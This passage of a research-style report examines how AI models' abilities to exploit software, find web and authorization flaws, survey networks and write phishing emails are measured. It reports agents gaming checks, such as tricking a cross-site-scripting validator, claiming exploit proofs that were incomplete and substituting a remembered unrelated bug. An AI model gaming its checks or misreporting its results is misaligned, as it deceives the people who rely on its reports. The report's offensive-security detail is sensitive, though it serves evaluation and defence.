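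ExploitBench came out the same month. This table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which a model reached each tier in at least one of three runs. The last column counts only the top flag.

| Model | Reached the code (tier 5) | Triggered the bug (tier 4) | Memory inside the sandbox (tier 3) | Memory outside it (tier 2) | Ran its own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
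| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

If Lee and Brumley had stopped at triggering the bug, Mythos Preview would have looked about a third better than GPT-5.5. A test of code execution alone would have shown three of these models tied at zero, hiding the fact that they could already gain some control inside the sandbox. (GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one bug when it used OpenAI's own coding tool instead of the standard set-up.)

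ExploitBench also shows a weakness of the crash check. Some of its bugs are in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into machine code. They make V8 produce wrong code, which rarely causes a crash and which sanitizers usually miss. Mythos Preview still built complete exploits for three of these bugs, so checking an exploit's effect can prove that a bug is dangerous even when a crash check would miss it.

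By September, OpenAI's Astra model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70%.

The way OpenAI computes the score matters here. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model gets five attempts at each bug, and that a bug counts as complete if any of them ends in code execution. A perfect score therefore means at least one success in five on every bug. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of its attempts, whichever bug it is working on. Its chance of a perfect score is

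(1 − 0.3^5)^41 ≈ 0.91.

So a model that fails three times in ten would usually score 100% too. Astra may well be more consistent than that, since it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but the score alone doesn't show it.

OpenAI also thinks that Astra may have done better because it had seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given, CVE-2023-6702, but then recalled a different published bug, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to run code. This case suggests that Lee and Brumley's checks need a separate judge to catch unrelated shortcuts, at least at the top of the ladder, although Lee and Brumley had argued otherwise. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, by contrast, had built an unusually dependable exploit for CVE-2023-6702.

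To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's code execution rate was 39.0%, against 5.5% for Sol. OpenAI attributes Sol's low rate to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for Sol in a run with fewer restrictions, so Astra's rate is about three to seven times Sol's.

Memory alone does not explain the drop from 100% to 39.0%. Since 39.0% of 20 bugs is 7.8, the new figure is presumably an average over several attempts rather than the best of five. The new test also includes official Chrome releases as targets, and OpenAI warns that some of the bugs may not permit code execution at all. Astra clearly can exploit bugs it has never seen, and during the test it even found and used two that nobody had known about.

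Models still fail most ExploitGym tasks. Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3% in OpenAI's tests, which used a revised set of 869 tasks and had no time limit. These changes make the scores hard to compare with those from May, when Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in May, but TestingCatalog reported 25.95% for the same model in June. Much of that difference probably comes from the test conditions.

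### The defences each test left out

An exploit proves that an attack works against the tested configuration. Modern software has defences that make bugs harder to exploit, and each of these tests left out some of those defences.

Address randomisation places a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts, so an attacker cannot know in advance where anything is. A stack canary is a secret value that the program checks to detect certain memory overwrites. V8's heap sandbox confines the memory that holds a web page's objects, so corrupting one object does not give access to everything else. The browser also has an outer process sandbox, which limits what a whole tab can do to the computer.

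| Test | Main defences left on | Defences off or absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 147 | The shell's ban on file access | The browser's process sandbox and other outer layers |
| ExploitGym, main results | Ordinary user permissions | Address randomisation, stack canaries, V8's heap sandbox |
| ExploitBench | Address randomisation, stack canaries, V8's heap sandbox | The rest of the browser, including its process sandbox |

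Switching the defences back on in ExploitGym cut Mythos Preview's successes from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. GPT-5.4 also lost one of its best results. With the defences off, it had managed to run code starting from a report of a bug that crashed only V8's debugging version and caused a harmless error message in the normal one.

These falls probably overstate the effect of the defences, because Wang and colleagues repeated only the tasks that a model had already solved once. A model that solves a task on two attempts out of three would lose a third of its successes in a repeat even if nothing had changed. That rate seems realistic, because on the 18 ExploitBench bugs where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it did so in a median of two runs out of three.

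Testers can also easily get the configuration wrong by accident. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser with no human guidance, and after 29 hours it had a working chain of exploits. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. The exploits worked, but on a version that hardly anyone uses, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt them to the official one. In separate tests of Astra, the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

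### How many runs it takes to show reliability

How often a model produces a working exploit is different from how reliably that exploit works. Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 0.6% of its attempts to exploit Firefox, but the automatic check identified the two exploits that worked, so the low success rate mostly raised the cost of obtaining them.

Exploit reliability is the share of attempts in which a finished exploit works under stated conditions. Many exploits depend partly on chance factors, such as how the program has arranged its memory at that moment, so estimating reliability takes repeated trials.

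Suppose an exploit works on all of its *n* test runs. If its true reliability is *p*, the chance of such a perfect record is *p*^*n*. The usual 95% lower limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

Twenty successes in 20 runs support a claim that an exploit is at least about 86% reliable, but not 95% or 99%. An exploit with a reliability below 86% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

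| Runs without a failure | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Showing 99% takes 299 runs without a single failure. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 in total.

The formula is valid only if the runs are independent and conditions vary as they would in real use. A tester who restores the same saved copy of a machine before every run may also restore the same arrangement of memory, so 299 successes could be no stronger evidence of reliability than a single success.

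ExploitBench avoids that mistake by changing the conditions between rounds, but it has only three rounds, and passing all three supports a reliability of just 37%. The agent can also submit any number of times. An exploit that works half the time passes all three rounds one time in eight, so over ten submissions it has about a 74% chance of passing at least once. Lee and Brumley expect their rule to favour reliable exploits, and it surely does, but they say they do not measure reliability when the version or the state of memory is uncertain.

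A developer could easily report the reliability of each finished exploit, even though the benchmarks don't, and could also use it as a training target. A call to ExploitBench's grading program takes a few seconds at most. At three seconds per run, 299 runs would take 15 minutes. For a kernel exploit that needs a one-minute restart each time, they would take about five hours.

### Only one attempt

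Cheng and colleagues point out that a real operation may allow only one attempt, which is why buyers of exploits care so much about stability. Mythos Preview's exploit for CVE-2023-6702 was notable because it worked almost every time, while the published exploits for this bug worked only some of the time. One of ExploitBench's creators had discussed the approach the model used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

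High reliability in the lab also applies only to the version tested. Carlini and colleagues say their kernel exploits would probably stop working on a kernel rebuilt with different settings. Wang and colleagues say kernel exploits are difficult in general because other programs keep changing the layout of memory, some bugs depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

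Suppose an exploit works 95% of the time on one version of a program and never on any other, and the attacker thinks there is a 60% chance that the target runs that version. The chance of success is 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%. Further lab testing would not raise it much, because most of the uncertainty is about which version the target runs.

A failed attempt is hard to interpret in the field, but it gives the attacker some information. Of every 100 such attacks, 40 fail because the target runs the wrong version and 3 fail by chance, so after a failure there is about a 7% chance that the version was right. A second attempt would therefore succeed less than 7% of the time. It may be impossible if the first attempt crashed the program, and a crash can also alert the defenders.

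In ExploitGym, by contrast, the agent can request a clean copy of the target at any time, and some of the successes with defences on relied on repeated guessing. An exploit that works half the time will succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time, if somebody resets the machine after each failure. Against a single real target that allows one try, its chance of success is 50%. That may be enough for an attacker with thousands of possible targets, who could still compromise about half of them.

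## Web, authorization and logic flaws

Web applications usually run in languages such as PHP, Python or Java, which stop a bad memory access before it does harm, so sanitizers detect few of their flaws. Attackers mostly get these applications to do something ordinary, such as running a database query or returning a page, with the wrong content or for the wrong person. Some of the flaws that allow this have an effect that a program can recognise, while others produce a normal response to a normal request.

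### Web flaws that a program can confirm

Applications query databases in SQL, and an application is open to SQL injection if text that a user types can change the query. It can be hard to tell from the returned page whether this has happened. When an agent claims to have found such a flaw, XBOW asks it for two requests, one that should make the database wait one second and one that should make it wait five. Ordinary code then sends both and compares the response times. Dolan-Gavitt says this suits language models because the agent can adapt the requests to an unusual target while the check stays the same.

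The table shows where the main kinds of check, which he calls validators, fall in his taxonomy.

| Check | Must the owner cooperate? | Must a person set it up? | Good for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A secret in a private profile field or an administrators' page | Usually | Yes | Hunting in one chosen application |
| A flag that a script places in a file, a database or an internal web server | Yes | No | Scanning many open-source applications |
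| Evidence that a script replays from outside | No | No | Bug bounties |
| Indirect signs of a file read, code execution or SQL injection | No | No | Bug bounties, with somewhat more false positives |

An attacker can trick some web applications into fetching pages on the attacker's behalf. XBOW tests for this flaw with an internal web server, a small server that holds a flag and is connected to the target's private network. Outsiders can't reach that server, so an agent that returns the flag must have made the target fetch it. One of XBOW's agents found such a flaw in Apache Druid, a database system.

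Replaying evidence from outside takes more care because a website may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the attack. For example, some flaws let an attacker store an error page in a site's cache, which then serves it to other visitors. XBOW's validator first sends a normal request ten times to check which responses vary without an attack. It then sends the altered request, which should produce an error, and finally requests the page normally to check whether the error remains. It also gives each test its own random label so that real visitors don't receive the broken page.

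These checks let XBOW search on a large scale. It collected details of about 25 million repositories on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and ranked them by how likely they were to contain a realistic web application. It planted flags in the repositories it chose and attacked each repository 100 times for each of four groups of flaws. By the time of the 2025 talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of about 650 more. Finding the maintainers and sending them reports was the hardest part to automate.

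Going by the talk's breakdown, about 170 of the 174 flaws were of kinds that a script can confirm. Just over half were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser as if it came from the site. These shares don't show which flaws are most common in web applications, because XBOW searched for the ones it could check.

### How agents fooled the checks

Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases where an agent fooled the validator for cross-site scripting. This validator opens an address the agent supplies and watches for a pop-up message on the target's site.

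- The first version did not confirm that the address was an ordinary web address, so the agent supplied one that contained its own script.
- XBOW had switched off a browser protection that keeps websites apart, and the agent used the gap to rewrite the browser's history.
- To help agents get past filters, XBOW had also accepted a message in the browser's log instead of a pop-up. An agent used this to pass without a real flaw.

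This kind of cheating is harder with planted flags, though an agent may still reach one by an uninteresting route. When XBOW left an application's default password in place, agents logged in as the administrator and read the flag, so XBOW learned to change the passwords first.

Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era*, a consultant's account of tests between April and July 2026, reports that models often claimed to have proved an exploit when the proof was incomplete or missing. The consultant wrote a simple program that made Claude Opus 4.7 examine every file and demanded a repeatable proof. The model then passed the company's hiring test in 51 minutes for $29. Simpler requests had not achieved this. The program introduced both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much the demand for proof contributed.

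Even a well-built check with an unguessable flag can report success when the agent hasn't found a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of home storage devices, many of which have a web application that deliberately lets users read any file on the device. An agent that reads the flag through this application has only used a feature. A better flag wouldn't help, because whether the access is a flaw depends on what the makers intended.

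### A customer, an invoice and an accountant

A logic flaw is a gap between what the code does and what its designers meant it to do. An authorization flaw is a logic flaw that lets a user see or change what belongs to someone else. This piece of a toy web application may or may not have one:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return Invoice.query.get(number)
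```

The second line lets in any logged-in user, and the last line looks up an invoice by its number. Suppose Anna, a customer of a design firm, asks for invoice 1042, which belongs to another customer, Ben. The server returns it with the usual success code. Anna has read Ben's private invoice, so the firm has a breach, even though nothing crashed and no outsider's code ran.

Now suppose Anna is the firm's accountant. The request, code and response are all the same, but the application is working as it should.

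| Who opens Ben's invoice | Verdict | Fact that settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben | Permitted | It is his invoice |
| Another customer | Breach | The firm keeps its customers' invoices private |
| The firm's accountant | Permitted | The job requires it |
| An accountant who left last month | Breach | The job has ended |
| Someone on the support desk | Unclear | The firm may never have decided |

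None of these facts is in the four lines of code. Some may be elsewhere in the application, and others may be known only to the people who run the firm. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) use a similar invoice example and point out that the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents.

Software testers call this the oracle problem, the difficulty of telling whether a program's behaviour is correct for a given input. Besides implicit oracles, Barr and colleagues describe oracles taken from a written specification and oracles derived from other evidence, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Where none of these is available, a person has to judge. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) notes that authorization flaws have no universal check like the sanitizer.

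Some attackers can avoid the oracle problem. Someone who wants Ben's invoices knows when they have one, whether or not the firm meant to allow access. The designers' intention matters much more to testers, bounty hunters and others who search for flaws in general, because an application is supposed to return most of the records it returns.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it tested Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues say that with logic bugs they lose the ability to validate the model's findings almost perfectly, because the program never takes an easily identified forbidden action. They still say the model can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. Their example is that it understands a login function should admit only authorized users. This is an easy case because nearly every login function has that purpose. They give no error rate for harder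 cases.

The logic bugs also vary in how clear the developers' intention is. Some are in cryptography libraries and would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. Public standards set out which certificates a program must reject, so if a library accepts a forged one, that is strong proof of a flaw. Another bug is in the Linux kernel, which reveals one of its internal addresses and so helps an attacker defeat address randomisation. The kernel's developers wrote that behaviour on purpose, so someone has to decide which of their aims should take priority.

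### How often AI systems misjudge permissions

In 2025, AI models were poor at finding authorization flaws. *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, tested three AI coding tools on real open-source applications. The tools searched for insecure direct object references (IDORs), which are flaws that let a user get someone else's record by supplying its number. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4 model, reported 59 of them. Semgrep's staff judged 13 to be real and 46, or 78%, to be false. The other two tools did worse, and all three together produced 15 real findings and 93 false ones.

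The false reports looked plausible. What mattered most was where the application checked permissions.

| Where the application checks permission | Claude Code's reports | Real flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 16 | 11 |
| In the same function or file | 6 | 3 |
| Spread across several files | 19 | 0 |
| Automatically, in the framework | 18 | 0 |

(The last column adds up to 14, one more than the company's total.) All 37 reports in the bottom two rows were false. In many of these cases the application did check permission, but the model missed the check. A model that reads more of the code should make fewer of these errors. Semgrep's staff also saw models report access to data as a flaw when the designers had meant everyone to see it, as with public profiles. Reading more code may not prevent this second kind of error, because the code doesn't always show what the designers wanted.

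Work from 2026 suggests that careful reading helps a lot. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 known authorization flaws from 25 open-source applications. Their system lists an application's routes (the kinds of request it accepts) and gives each one to an AI agent. The agent writes down what the route must guarantee, finds the code that should enforce it, and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee.

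The system found 19 of the 30 flaws. The same model without this procedure found three, and two conventional code scanners found none. Without the procedure, the model used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed turns, and in most runs it stopped because it treated the job as finished. Much of its poor result therefore came from not looking everywhere. The full system missed 11 flaws, three on routes it had never listed and eight on routes it examined but misjudged.

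False alarms remain common. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed only 51% of the system's findings. That is better than the 22% for Claude Code in a 2025 test, but that test used different applications, and people judged the findings.

The difficulty remains with newer models. Semgrep (2026) ran its own product and Mythos on the same four applications and counted 63 authorization flaws that only its own product had reported. Reviewers confirmed all 63 by hand, and 40 of them appeared in each of three runs. Semgrep has an interest in this result, but Mythos evidently missed dozens of permission errors even though it is extremely good at finding memory errors.

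Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Discovery or Memorization?*, using 132 real logic flaws. They removed the names and other marks that would let a model recognise the software, and allowed each attempt 20 minutes and $5. The best of six systems, which used Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. On a sample of 20 flaws, restoring the names raised the average success rate from 21% to 41%, so tests that leave the names in may largely measure what a model remembers.

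The most common failure, at 35%, was not working out what each user should be denied access to. In Gitea, a system for storing code, a collaborator with read-only access must not be able to obtain an unpublished release. GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in Gitea but never identified this rule. Another 14% of failures came from misjudging a result. One model, for example, treated the server's success code as proof, although the page displayed a message that access was unauthorized.

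More time did not help much. Yang and colleagues retested ten flaws that no system had solved, allowing an hour and $50 per attempt and adding two newer OpenAI models. Only eight of 160 attempts succeeded, four of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model the researchers tried, so the test did not measure its ability to solve these flaws.

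### A good check for a known flaw

To score these attempts, Yang and colleagues needed an automatic check for every flaw. One very good check covers a flaw in Graylog, a system for managing log files, that let ordinary users create access tokens for the administrator's account. Users are allowed to create tokens for their own accounts, and the server gives the same successful response in both cases. The check therefore records which account made the request and which account the new token belongs to, and reports success only if the two differ and the token is real.

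Each check had to report success when a known exploit ran against the flawed version and report nothing on the fixed one. Yang and colleagues reviewed all the attempts and found no false positives or false negatives, so a check for a logic flaw can apparently be about as accurate as a sanitizer report.

Each check covers only one flaw that somebody has already found, explained and fixed. A model drafted the specifications from the public warnings, the fixes and the code, and people verified every specification. Yang and colleagues dropped 15 of their 154 candidates because there wasn't enough public evidence. Their checks also don't cover any other flaws that an agent finds, including the four defects that GPT-5.4 reported in Gitea.

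### Writing the rules down in advance

If a check is possible once the rule is known, developers could write the rules down before anyone breaks them. The simplest way to do this is a permission table with a row for each route and a column for each role, such as customer or accountant. The applications that Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 routes. With five roles, the table would have 1,100 entries, which would take one person about nine hours at half a minute each. The largest application, with 999 routes, would take about 42 hours, which is tedious but feasible for a company.

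A table of roles isn't enough for the invoice example, though. Customers may open only their own invoices, so the check also needs data on who owns each one. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks unauthorized requests while an application runs, and that system also needs ownership information to catch such flaws effectively. With that information, such a system can be very accurate. *BACGUARD* reports no false positives in 1,732 realistic requests, which puts the true false-positive rate below about 0.22%.

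The system can also generate its policy from a description of the application's interface or from recorded traffic, which saves work. But a policy based on traffic could allow a flaw that people already use every day.

A two-account test can detect authorization flaws without a table of permissions. The tester logs in as Anna and as Ben, requests Ben's invoice from both accounts, and compares the responses. If Anna also receives the invoice, the test reports a breach. This is one of the few checks for authorization flaws that also works on live sites, because many sites let anyone open two accounts. It gives a false positive whenever the two users are supposed to share the data.

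*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* explains that comparing server responses can identify when one user reads another's data without authorization, but not when one user changes it. For example, a server might reply "done" without changing anything. The study therefore checks the database directly, which only someone in control of the application can do.

A test that changes data can also invalidate a later test. In one of the runs that Yang and colleagues recorded, an agent was testing whether one user could delete another's login key. It first deleted the key from the owner's account, so the second attempt could no longer show whether this was possible.

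Judging a repair requires checking for more than breaches. Some of the AI-written repairs in the *Repairing Broken Access Control* study stopped the attack by denying access to everyone. In the invoice example, such a repair would pass a test that only checks whether Anna the customer gets in, even though it would also lock out Ben and the accountant. The study therefore also tests whether permitted users can still do their work.

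A tester can also write down a rule by planting a flag by hand. For example, putting a secret string in Ben's private profile sets the rule that no other customer may read it. XBOW used such flags to look for logic flaws in Redmine, a project management system, and its agent found a way past the permission rules. The flag made the result easy to confirm, but somebody first had to decide which parts of Redmine were private. Dolan-Gavitt says that, as a rule of thumb, the method applies to flaws that reveal information. He suggests that future agents might plant the flags themselves, in which case a model would decide what is private.

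### Rules that a model writes and a fuzzer attacks

*Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step system in which a model writes the rules and then tries to break them.

1. A model reads the code and documentation and writes a threat model, which lists what an attacker controls and what the program has to protect.
2. The model inspects the code piece by piece. If a piece looks unsafe, it reports a possible bug. If a piece looks safe, it writes down the condition that makes it safe, called an invariant, and inserts it into the program as a test.
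3. A fuzzer looks for an input that breaks the invariant. For some numerical conditions it also receives a signal that shows how close it has come.
4. When an invariant breaks, a model decides whether the program has a bug or the invariant was wrong. A wrong invariant goes back for revision.
5. The system validates each possible bug before reporting it, and it needs an input that an outsider could really supply.

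An ordinary agent tests only the places it has already flagged as suspicious. This system also tests the places the model classified as safe, where any missed bugs would be.

The model wrote an invariant for gpsd, a program that reads satellite navigation receivers. It required that the number of visible satellites never exceed 184, the most the program had room for. Several parts of the program copied this count from incoming data without checking it, and the fuzzer soon violated the invariant. When another report exposed the same problem, the developers fixed the one place where the program had read out of bounds. A sanitizer would then have reported nothing on that input, but the invariant still failed because other parts of the program kept storing counts above 184.

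Months later, an input with more than 184 satellites broke the invariant again, but this time the input was legitimate, because one make of receiver reports up to 230. The model had taken the rule from a limit in the program, and both were wrong. The developers raised the limit to 230. When an invariant breaks, the program and the rule disagree, and somebody still has to work out which one to change.

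On two sets of bugs from real projects, the system found 59 and 58 bugs, including new ones, while Claude Code found 44 and 36. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Broken invariants led directly to 45 of the 117 bugs the system found. A test input can reproduce the bugs in both sets, so a machine could confirm the findings.

Luo and colleagues also report 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven projects. Going by their descriptions, about ten involve no low-level memory or arithmetic error. One of these let users of a networking tool bypass its access rules. No sanitizer could confirm such findings, so Luo and colleagues read each report, traced the code and judged for themselves whether the behaviour violated the developers' intentions. Maintainers have fixed or confirmed 16 of the 22, including seven of the ten. They seem to have accepted these ten and the memory and arithmetic errors at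 similar rates, although the numbers are small and some reports were still open.

The method can miss permission flaws. A rule that is too strict tends to fail, which lets the model correct it, but one that is too loose may never fail. If the model assumes that anyone with a login may open any invoice, no input from the fuzzer can break that rule, so one customer can go on reading another's invoices. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on the system, makes the related objection that a model that misunderstands the code will write its misunderstanding into the program. The commentary also calls the threat model a single point of failure because every later step depends on it.

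A fuzzer avoids the problem of one model repeating another's mistakes, but it only finds inputs that break a rule. A model still writes the rule and interprets any violations.

Rules can also come from software other than the program under test. *LogicScan* (Liu and Li, 2026) takes rules from mature, widely used smart contracts, which are programs that manage money on a blockchain, and looks for newer contracts that lack those rules or enforce them weakly. However, a new contract may differ on purpose, and a mistake that most of the mature contracts share would look like a rule.

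### Who checks the rule

Writing down what the owners intended therefore moves the human judgment to an earlier stage. A machine can test thousands of requests against a rule, but it can't determine from the rule alone whether the rule matches what they wanted. Mathematical proofs have the same limit. PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, describes a system from the Australian bank CommBank in which a language model translates written policies into formal rules. A solver, a program that works by strict logic, then proves whether the rules allow a given action. If the model mistranslates a policy, the solver's proof is still valid for the mistranslated rule, but it may not hold for the original policy.

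In practice, people who know the application well enough verify the rules. Yang and colleagues' reviewers compared each specification with the public warning and the fix, which exist only for known flaws. For new flaws, Luo and colleagues made an initial judgment and the maintainers made the final decision. PentesterLab describes how WorkOS, which sells login software, searches its own code for authorization flaws. Repeated scans cost much less than human review, so WorkOS puts much of its effort into validating findings and using earlier mistakes to improve the system.

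Reviewing a rule can be much less work than reviewing every report. Once the design firm decides that accountants may open all invoices, a program can apply that decision to every request. But the firm may not have decided whether support staff may open invoices. If it hasn't, a report that calls their access to Ben's invoice a flaw is neither right nor wrong until the firm decides.

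## Reconnaissance and initial access

Before outsiders can test a company's permission rules, they have to find out which machines and people the company has. Reconnaissance produces a list of claims, such as that one machine runs a mail server or that a certain employee handles invoices. A program can often check whether a claim is true, but it can't check from outside whether the list is complete. The attacker doesn't learn whether anything on the list is useful until a later stage succeeds.

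### Fifty machines, of which a survey finds 45

A survey of a company's network may miss some machines, but a program can easily check each one it lists by contacting it and seeing whether, for example, a mail server answers. An answer is good evidence that the entry is correct, while silence is weaker evidence that it is wrong, since the machine may be switched off or behind a firewall. Defenders can also plant false answers. Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?*, simulate decoys that each advertise 780 open ports (numbered entry points for services) and then stall the scanner for five minutes.

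A human usually has to check information gathered about people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, built an AI tool that searches the web and writes a profile of a person. The profiles were accurate in 88% of cases, but someone had to read them to determine this.

The attacker can't tell from the survey's 45 entries that five machines are missing, because the list would look the same if the company owned only 45. The person who built the network knows there are 50 and can score the survey at 90%.

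A second survey helps a little in estimating the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what fraction of the next catch is marked. Similarly, if the first survey found 45 machines, and the second finds 40, of which 36 were already on the first list, then the first survey seems to have found 36/40 = 90% of all machines. That gives an estimated total of 45/0.9 = 50.

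This works only if the two surveys miss machines independently. If a firewall hides the same five machines from both, each survey finds the same 45 and the estimate is exactly 45, which wrongly suggests that no machines were missed. *Incalmo* (2025), a study of AI systems that attack simulated networks, describes a related mistake. Some of its networks required one scan from outside and another from inside, and the AI seemed not to account for the possibility that the two could give different results.

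Örsdemir and colleagues gave a simulated AI agent ten minutes to survey 10, 100 or 1,000 machines. They could measure the share of open ports it found because they had designed the networks.

| How the agent scans | 10 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One machine at a time | 100% | 52.2% | 5.4% |
| In batches | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are for a "frontier" model whose speed and accuracy the researchers assumed, so they are better evidence about the scanning method than about AI. The simulation also leaves out the problem of the five hidden machines, because every set-up found every machine. An attacker who scans one machine at a time knows which machines are left to scan, but will find it much harder to notice a machine that never made it onto the list.

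A real institution can also supply a total. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about the staff of a German university, starting from email addresses as an outside attacker might. The university cooperated, so they knew it had 7,741 employees, and they found information about 4,010 of them, or 52%. An outside attacker who found the same 4,010 people wouldn't have known the total. Even the researchers didn't know how much public information they had missed, since they used only the first five search results for each address.

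### Facts that turn out to be useful

Reconnaissance can produce accurate information that doesn't help the attacker. For example, knowing which version of an old mail server a machine runs is useless if no available exploit works on it.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* shows that a discovery's usefulness can stay hidden until later in an attack. Several models searched a test copy of AISI's own research platform for weaknesses. Reading the source code produced the most findings that the models rated high or critical, but an experienced engineer judged many of them less serious or impossible to exploit. An agent working inside the running system found a five-step route to other users' data. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and routine review would probably have missed it. Someone grading each discovery on its own might well have given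 the first step no credit.

Experts can judge usefulness earlier. For *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), professional penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, counted "leads", usable paths that the AI identified but never followed. Counting leads gives an agent credit for good reconnaissance even if it fails later, but it relies on the testers' opinion that an untried path would have worked.

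### Three ways in

Initial access has clearer checks than reconnaissance, at least when the attacker is dealing with a machine.

An attacker can check a stolen password accurately and almost at once by trying to log in, because the system either accepts or rejects it. An accepted password may not be enough to get in, since many systems also require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Each attempt usually leaves a record, so repeated attempts are risky. In AISI's exercise, the more advanced of two monitoring systems flagged the agent's repeated attempts to take on other credentials, while the other, a basic commercial system, flagged nothing.

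A software exploit shows that it worked through its effect, as in the lab, usually when the attacker's program connects back from the target.

Deceiving a person gives a much poorer signal of success. The usual method is phishing, in which a message tricks someone into opening a link or giving away a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Researchers put a different link in each email, and a server records which links people open. An attacker can do the same, so this check works about as well in a real attack as in a study.

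A recorded click is a fairly clear signal, although it doesn't yet give the attacker access. Czybik and colleagues measured clicks, not stolen passwords. The absence of a click can mean that the person saw through the message, hasn't opened it yet or never will. In an earlier version of their study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues say that only 60 of 101 participants claimed their gift card within a week or clicked. Some of the other 41 may not have read their email.

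An employer can learn more about how its employees respond to phishing than an attacker can. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an experiment in which a company sent 14,733 employees eight simulated phishing emails each over more than a year and also recorded which suspicious emails they reported. An attacker normally can't see those reports, so they couldn't tell an employee who ignored the email from one who alerted the security team.

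Testers also can't repeat the test on the same person under the same conditions, because the person remembers the last email, whereas a program can be restored from a saved copy. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), 108 older volunteers each received between one and three AI-written emails, and twelve (11%) clicked. Heiding and Lermen warn that getting several messages within a few days may have made people more cautious.

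### How many people it takes to learn something

To compare two versions of a message, then, an attacker or researcher has to send them to two groups of people. Suppose one version has a true click rate of 10% and the other 12%. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of people needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800.

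Finding out which of two emails is slightly better takes 7,600 people, none of whom can be a fresh subject again, whereas a sanitizer can check a small program on 7,600 inputs in minutes.

Heiding and Lermen argue that attackers could test different prompts, models and templates on small pilot groups and work through hundreds of variations within hours. This is plausible for large differences, since about 16 people per group are enough to tell a 12% click rate from 54%. But small pilots are not much use for detecting small improvements. In their study, emails from Meta's model got 8 clicks out of 91 and emails from OpenAI's got none out of 33. If both models had the same true click rate, a split at least this favourable to Meta's would happen about 8% of the time, so we can't conclude from the study that one writes more convincing emails than the other.

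A criminal who sends millions of emails has enough recipients to make finer comparisons. But Czybik and colleagues point out that filters can catch a campaign once it shows a pattern, such as repeated sender names, so filters may also detect a large test.

### Studies of AI-written phishing

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and divided them into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

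This shows the AI emails worked far better than ordinary phishing, but it is weaker evidence that AI matches human experts. With about 25 people per group, a 54% result is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 72%. The comparison also favoured the AI, which wrote a separate email for each person, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group.

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026 as part of the university's mandatory phishing training. A senior researcher wrote individual emails to 100 people, with seven minutes to research and write each one. For another 3,310 people, small AI models running on the researchers' own hardware researched and wrote the emails for about three cents each. Everyone else got a generic email. The personalised AI emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one.

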